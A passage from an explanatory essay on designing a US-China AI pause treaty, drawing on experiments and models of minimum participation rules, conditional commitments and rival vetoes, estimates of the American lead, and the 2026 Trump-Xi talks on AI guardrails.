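Economists call these conditions minimum participation rules and have studied them mostly in environmental treaties, nearly all of which have one. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, asked why countries accept such rules when each would rather leave the work to others. In their model, countries first agree on the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and only then set their policies. Some of the countries form a coalition, and the minimum keeps it from breaking up. Even countries that do not plan to sign often support the rule, because it gets others to act.

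That last result suggests that a government negotiating an AI pause could vote for a demanding entry clause it never intends to meet. The model also concerns how many countries join, whereas an AI treaty depends mainly on which ones do.

Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, tested different minimums in a laboratory. Groups of four people could each join an institution that made its members contribute everything they had to a common project. For every 10 units a person started with, the outcomes were:

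- 16 units each if all four joined;
- 12 for each member and 22 for the outsider if three joined and the fourth contributed nothing;
- 10 each if nobody contributed.

Some groups needed all four members to join, some needed three, and some tried for four and fell back to three if that failed. The lower requirement did not produce more agreements, and the groups that required all four, or tried for four first, earned the most overall. Gerber and colleagues point out that a person who joins under such a rule is committed only if enough others join too, which is the same protection the two-state treaty provides.

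In a later experiment, the players voted on the minimum number of members. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports that the rule worked very well when the best result required every player to join. When it required only some of them, players often deliberately blocked profitable coalitions, perhaps because they resented the free riders.

An AI pause looks more like the case in which everyone is needed, at least for the two leading powers. The climate still benefits somewhat if only half the world cuts its carbon emissions, but if only one leading power halts AI development, the other may build the dangerous system a few months later. The laboratory results therefore support requiring both to join. But Gerber and colleagues studied identical players with perfect enforcement, and nobody in their groups would have been worse off if all four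 joined. The nuclear test ban treaty required ratification by governments that opposed it, and it is still not in force.

Barrett is more sceptical about conditions on entry. He finds that the Kyoto Protocol's entry threshold did little to change anyone's behaviour. Russia joined with a limit well above its emissions, and China and India had no limits. Canada ratified, yet its emissions in 2005 were about 30 percentage points above its target. A treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require substantial change, but Barrett argues that strengthening one of these tends to weaken another. An AI treaty would repeat Kyoto's mistake if negotiators secured China's ratification by raising the compute cap to a level that no Chinese company had reached.

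Barrett (2013) later found that treaties can easily coordinate countries that know for certain where a catastrophe begins and would gain much more by avoiding it than they would spend. When the net benefit is smaller, treaties typically fail. Nobody knows how much computation would produce an uncontrollable AI system, so governments could agree that a threshold exists and still argue about how close to it they may go.

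### "I will if you will"

Some economists want to make each country's commitment conditional on the others'. *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation* (Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, 2015) proposes that climate negotiators agree on one carbon price for every country, so that each could tell the others "I will if you will."

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, tested this idea with groups of four people who had different resources and interests. Some groups negotiated a single minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal applied to everyone, so nobody could be committed to more than they had offered. In other groups, each person made an individual pledge. In the rest, everyone had to approve a package that set a separate contribution for each person.

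With enforcement, people under the common minimum invested 83% of the ideal amount, compared with 45% under individual pledges and 48% under tailored packages. The packages did badly mainly because any participant could veto them, and only 43% of those negotiations produced an agreement. Without enforcement, investment fell to 52% under the common minimum and 34% under each of the other two approaches.

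This suggests that the United States and China should bargain over one number, such as a compute cap for both, before they discuss separate allowances for chips, data centres and research. If one proposed 10²⁴ FLOP and the other 10²⁶, the higher cap would apply to both because it is less restrictive. The drawback is that the government less worried about AI would set the limit for both, and that limit might be too high to prevent the danger even if both obeyed it.

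Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that laboratory results may not carry over to real negotiations. The advantage over tailored packages also disappeared when all four participants had the same resources and interests. That result offers AI negotiators little reassurance, since the United States is ahead of China in the race.

A matching agreement is more flexible. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* (Molina, Akçay and colleagues, 2020) studies a version in which each of two countries first announces how much it will cut its emissions for every unit the other cuts, and then chooses its own unconditional cut. In an AI agreement, the United States might promise to shut down two chips for every one that China shut down. If China then shut down 10,000, the United States would have to shut down 20,000, in addition to any it had chosen to shut down unconditionally.

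Molina and colleagues show that in a two-country climate model, such promises lower emissions and leave both countries better off, without needing a central authority. They have not solved the model for many countries, and the result depends on both countries keeping their promises. The result also fits AI less well than climate, because each tonne of carbon avoided reduces the damage a little, while a country that has shut down half its chips may still be able to train a dangerous system with the rest.

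### A rival's veto

The most common objection to a named-state condition is that it gives a rival a veto. If a treaty required China's ratification, China could block it by doing nothing, or demand concessions in return for ratifying. Barrett describes similar bargaining over the Kyoto Protocol. After the United States refused to join, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land before they would ratify, which weakened the treaty.

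How much the veto harms a state depends on what the state would do without it. With the payoffs above, if China refused, the United States could continue and get 1 or halt alone and get 0. It would continue with or without the treaty, so the veto doesn't make it worse off. People who think a second dangerous project makes catastrophe much more likely would value halting alone more than continuing. For them, the condition prevents a worthwhile halt. Supporters and opponents of the condition disagree more about the value of halting alone than about any point of treaty law.

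A government can also use the condition as an excuse, promising to stop as soon as its rival does while knowing that the rival will refuse. European offers on climate show how little such a promise may achieve. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax on condition that other industrialised countries adopted one too. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. Before the Kyoto agreement, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others did the same, and eventually settled for 8%. Barrett calls this history "not encouraging." Europe might have done just as little without these offers, but they did not change other governments' minds.

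The third drawback is delay. While each government waits for the other to join, both keep training larger systems, and the treaty may take effect only after the danger it was meant to prevent has arisen.

Supporters of the condition reply that governments can act before a rival joins. A government can ratify now and be bound later. It gives up little by doing so, and it can test whether its rival is serious while preparing inspectors and domestic laws. It can also halt alone for a short, announced period and resume if its rival does not follow, which limits the loss but may be too brief for negotiations. Or a coalition of willing states can start without the hold-out. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest this for climate policy, starting with a club of major economies and bringing in others later through trade penalties and financial help. For AI, the club could take on the lighter duties at once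 and leave the ban until both leading powers had joined. None of these options would force a determined rival to stop, but the first and last would make good use of the wait.

### How long the United States could stop alone

The case for a short American halt depends on the size of the American lead. In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Estimates from 2026 are similar. Finke put the lead at about seven months, and a critic of Plan A put it at perhaps eight. *Agreements Have a Clock*, from November, assumes a six-month lead in its model but does not offer a new measurement. The true lead may well be shorter than any of these figures.

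China might need longer than these figures suggest to catch a halted leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates that a follower six months behind would take 12 months, because about 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes. But a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. How long a country could halt alone before China caught up therefore depends on China's supply of chips at least as much as on the gap between the two countries' best models.

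In the same model, slowing down alone can increase the overall risk of catastrophe. Some domestic safety rules make the leader less likely to cause one, but they slow it late in the race, when its systems are already very capable, and so let the follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. This result depends on one set of assumptions and would not apply to every pause, but it is still a good reason for a country that halts alone to do so early and set an end date.

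Even a three-month halt would leave little time for diplomacy. The American and Chinese presidents met three times in 2026, and more than three months passed between their first two meetings.

### What the 2026 talks achieved

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026. They signed nothing on the subject, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

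Trump and Xi met again in Washington on 25 September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they had agreed on a channel between their governments. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, described a more modest result: they would continue a dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of AI incidents. Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

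At their third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

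None of this limits the training of AI systems, and neither government has a treaty text to ratify. The talks therefore do not meet the entry threshold of Miotti and Wasil's treaty, let alone a condition that both powers ratify. They also fall well short of the deal that begins Plan A. PauseAI calls American and Chinese involvement crucial, but the two countries are now discussing guardrails, not a pause.

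The gradual path in MIRI's November 2025 draft is the closest match. Its first stage includes a joint declaration, and the understanding on military decisions is an unwritten version of part of that declaration. Its second stage includes secure lines between officials, and the September channel could become one of them. The second stage also includes yearly disclosures and advance notice of very large training runs, neither of which the two governments have announced. Promising such notice would be a modest next step, and the first directly related to a compute cap.

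US chip export controls make a joint pause harder to agree on. The United States tightened its restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the dispute over them remained unresolved. The restrictions may lengthen the American lead and so make a short unilateral pause safer. But they also give China a reason to suspect that a joint pause would be another way to hold it back, unless the United States offered to relax them in return for ratification.

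Terminology could also cause problems in a treaty. CBS News reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed in September to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. If negotiators used that term without defining it, a ban meant for systems far beyond human ability could appear to cover an ordinary chatbot.
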